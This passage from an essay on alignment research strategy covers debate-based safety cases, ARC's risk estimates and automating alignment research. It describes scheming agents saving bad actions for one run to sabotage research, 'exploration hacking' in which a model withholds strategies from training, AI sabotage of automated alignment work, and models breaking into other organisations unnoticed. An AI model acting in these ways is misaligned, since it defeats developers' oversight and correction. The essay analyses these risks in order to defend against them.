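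But the guarantee concerns an average over questions. If Alice lies on one question in a thousand, the first part of the bound falls by only about 0.00006, far less than the margin of 0.005. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out rare lies, which might include one about the diamond. It also treats the judge's verdicts as the truth, so it doesn't protect against a trick that still fools people after the debaters have reduced it to one small claim.

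The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him using the correct answers, which nobody has, so ordinary training would have to find him some other way. The bound on his size also grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten, so Alice can split each claim into only a few parts.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and later became co-authors. Developers who rely on a theorem also assume that its proof is right, and independent checking is good evidence for that.

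### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the developers reset the data centre.

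The case rests on four claims: that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that playing it well means answering all but a small share of questions correctly, that the error rate stays low in use, and that errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome. To support the third claim, the developers would keep debating the agent's actions during use and retrain it regularly.

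Buhl and colleagues can't tell where the human judges go wrong, so they make the worst-case assumption that the agent chose each remaining error to do as much harm as possible. They then argue that successful sabotage would take more errors than the agent can make.

For example, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage needs at least 30 bad actions. The agent then takes ten bad actions per run on average, and if they are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about one in four million. But a scheming agent might save its bad actions for the right moment. Over 100 runs, an average rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 bad actions, and these could all fall in one run. The developers must retrain the agent often enough to prevent this.

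| Unknown fact | How the design treats it | Present support |
|---|---|---|
| How a dishonest prover argues | Worst case | The theorem, on average over questions |
| What harm the remaining errors do | Worst case | None needed, since each error counts as deliberate |
| Whether arguments are stable | Worst case for safety, extrapolated for usefulness | No evidence yet that it holds for typical research questions |
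| Whether training finds the best strategies | Extrapolated | Developers can observe diminishing returns from training, but can't yet rule out that a model is holding back |
| Whether people judge small claims correctly | Extrapolated | Trial debates, and tests in fields such as maths where answers are known |
| How capable the agent is | Extrapolated | The agent is assumed to be only slightly superhuman, and so unable to manipulate its own training |

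Buhl and colleagues consider the row about training a major gap. Under "exploration hacking", a model avoids trying certain strategies that would earn high rewards, so that training never reinforces them. For example, in a form of debate that allows counterarguments, a model might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. They suggest, as one way to detect this, using the Alignment Research Center's heuristic explanations to work out why training has levelled off. If that worked, the center's theoretical research would support an assumption that the debate theorem does not settle.

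Debate has improved human judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not in experiments where the difference in information was small or absent. The paper says that the whole argument isn't strong with current techniques. The argument also fails where a few mistakes could be catastrophic, because retraining would come too late. The paper still says such a system could be useful for alignment research under careful restrictions.

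Safety engineers have used safety cases for much longer than alignment researchers have. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for using them mostly to justify a finished system, whereas safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. In a mixed design, developers who write down their extrapolated assumptions before training can plan measurements and change course when an assumption fails. If they write them down afterwards, they will be under pressure to choose assumptions that the finished model already satisfies.

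### Testing methods and assigning researchers

The worst-case test applies to algorithms, and probabilities can still guide the separate choice of how many people should work on them. Someone can therefore reject every method with a plausible failure story without being committed to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Suppose 100 researchers must divide their time between improving existing methods and looking for a replacement. There is a 25% chance that existing methods will break down, in which case only the replacement helps, and otherwise only the improvements help. Suppose also that the benefit of each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, and that both kinds are equally productive. If n people improve existing methods, the expected benefit is proportional to

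0.75 × √n + 0.25 × √(100 − n),

which is greatest when n = 90. If a breakdown would be by far the worse situation, whatever the researchers do, maximin would assign all 100 people to the replacement.

The other ten researchers can apply the worst-case test as strictly as they like. The best number of researchers to put on the replacement is about 6 if the chance of breakdown is 20%, and about 16 if it is 30%. If work on the replacement is half as productive, the best number at a 25% chance of breakdown falls from 10 to about 3. These results depend on the square roots, but they show how a plan based on expected value can include a small group doing worst-case research.

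Christiano holds a similar view. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding, and that he undervalued such work in 2016. He also thinks it is worth spending a little effort on the most promising ideas for fundamentally new methods, which would still be available if the correlated failures he fears occurred.

### A cut from 20% to 19.6%

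Christiano gives a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods will break down and a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years reduces risk by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. This estimate includes some smaller ways the work might help.

He doesn't show how he got from 10% to that result, but two illustrative inputs reproduce it. Suppose success would remove half of the takeover risk, and that ARC's working now accounts for 40% of the benefit. The relative reduction is then

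0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02,

and 2% of 20% is 0.4 percentage points. Only the 0.1 is Christiano's. Since his total also includes the smaller benefits, his own figures for the main route may be lower than these.

| Chance that ARC succeeds | Risk removed by success | Share due to working now | Takeover risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 19.60% |
| 10% | 80% | 60% | 19.04% |
| 10% | 25% | 20% | 19.90% |
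| 2% | 50% | 40% | 19.92% |

The chance that existing methods break down affects the result through the second column. Suppose it is 25%, and that takeover follows in half of those cases and in a tenth of the others. The total risk is then 12.5% + 7.5% = 20%, and 62.5% of it comes from the breakdown cases. A replacement that removed 80% of the risk from those cases would halve the total risk. If takeover followed in only 30% of the breakdown cases and the total risk stayed at 20%, the same replacement would remove 30% of the total, and ARC's work would reduce the risk only to 19.76%.

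Christiano thinks very few other options compete with a 0.4-point reduction in risk. He argues that if similarly funded projects were all equally promising, some of the gambles would pay off and greatly reduce the risk. Ten independent projects that each cut the remaining risk by 2% would bring it down from 20% to about 16.3%. The 0.4-point estimate is one director's judgement of his own organisation, and the table shows how much it depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

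### What counts as an existing method

One reader of the post thought the 20 to 30% figure made little sense. Christiano had written that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, so the reader asked how existing methods could "scale" to superintelligence when they already fail on current systems.

Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. Present systems misbehave but can't yet take over. He also thinks developers could push existing methods much harder than they do now. He described this as one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, because takeover might be most likely in a world where the methods could have worked but developers applied them badly.

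The reader still doubted that any deployed technique had a chance of scaling. The reader said that recent security incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates across models, although the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment, and that supervision was so poor that companies took weeks to notice their models breaking into other organisations. Christiano said that the deployed techniques he had in mind included adjustments to training tasks, extra training on documents about good behaviour, and AI monitors that check how people use a model.

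Another reader asked how the total risk of takeover could be only 20 to 30% if takeover was fairly likely even when existing methods could scale. Christiano answered that people might avoid takeover even if those methods broke down, by finding new methods or agreeing not to build uncontrollable AI. He had not meant that the other 70 to 80% of cases would be easy.

His definition gives the phrase a meaning that is hard to test. If any change to the training tasks counts as an existing method, a failure may show only that developers haven't yet found the right change. A testable forecast would have to specify how much further work the methods may receive and how much performance developers may give up. How to divide effort also depends on whether the methods fail in principle, which calls for new methods, or only in practice, which calls for more engineers, better tests and more time.

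### Leaving the theory to AI

Researchers could also put off the theoretical work until AI can do most of it. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could eventually build the superintelligence by themselves, they could build the research AI first and get its help. He now thinks it was a mistake to judge the difficulty of alignment by how hard it would be for people working alone.

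This reduces the value of early theory more for some kinds of work than for others. Carlsmith expects AI to automate research more easily when people can check the results by experiment or formal proof. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it, and he notes that experts already disagree about which alignment research is good. ARC does both kinds of research. A computer can score an algorithm that estimates a network's output, but nobody has a similar test for whether a definition of "explanation" is right or a failure story is plausible.

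Suppose researchers work for two years without much help from AI, and then have one year in which AI multiplies their speed. If AI makes them ten times faster, the first two years contribute 2/12, or about 17%, of the work. Using 17% instead of 40% for the share due to ARC working now would change the estimate from 19.6% to 19.83%. If conceptual research becomes only one and a half times faster, the first two years contribute 2/3.5, or about 57%. Carlsmith's argument therefore weakens the case for early theory most where answers are easy to check. He adds that automated experimental research could help people find better ways to evaluate conceptual work.

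Christiano expects AI to help, but not enough to make preparation irrelevant. If existing methods break down, he thinks people will probably gain months or years, rather than decades, to find another approach, and he considers even a four-year delay less likely than not. Many AI researchers working in parallel may be unable to work through a long chain of ideas in a short time. People may also not have enough time to understand an AI's solution in an unfamiliar field and decide whether to trust it. Meanwhile, ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its work as possible.

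Carlsmith also lists ways the plan to automate alignment research could fail. Developers might not give the automated researchers enough time or computing power, there might be too few examples of good alignment research to train them on, or the AI systems might sabotage the work. He still thinks developers should try extremely hard to make automation succeed, because human researchers are probably too few and too slow to keep up with AI that improves itself.

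Christiano's case for starting now also relies on an extrapolation. He says a description of future AI he wrote in 2016 fits the systems of 2026 well, and he suspects less will change between now and broadly superhuman AI than changed in those ten years. If he is right, theorists can already study roughly the kind of system they will eventually have to align. But some of their early work may not apply if later systems work on different principles, however strictly they test it against the worst case.
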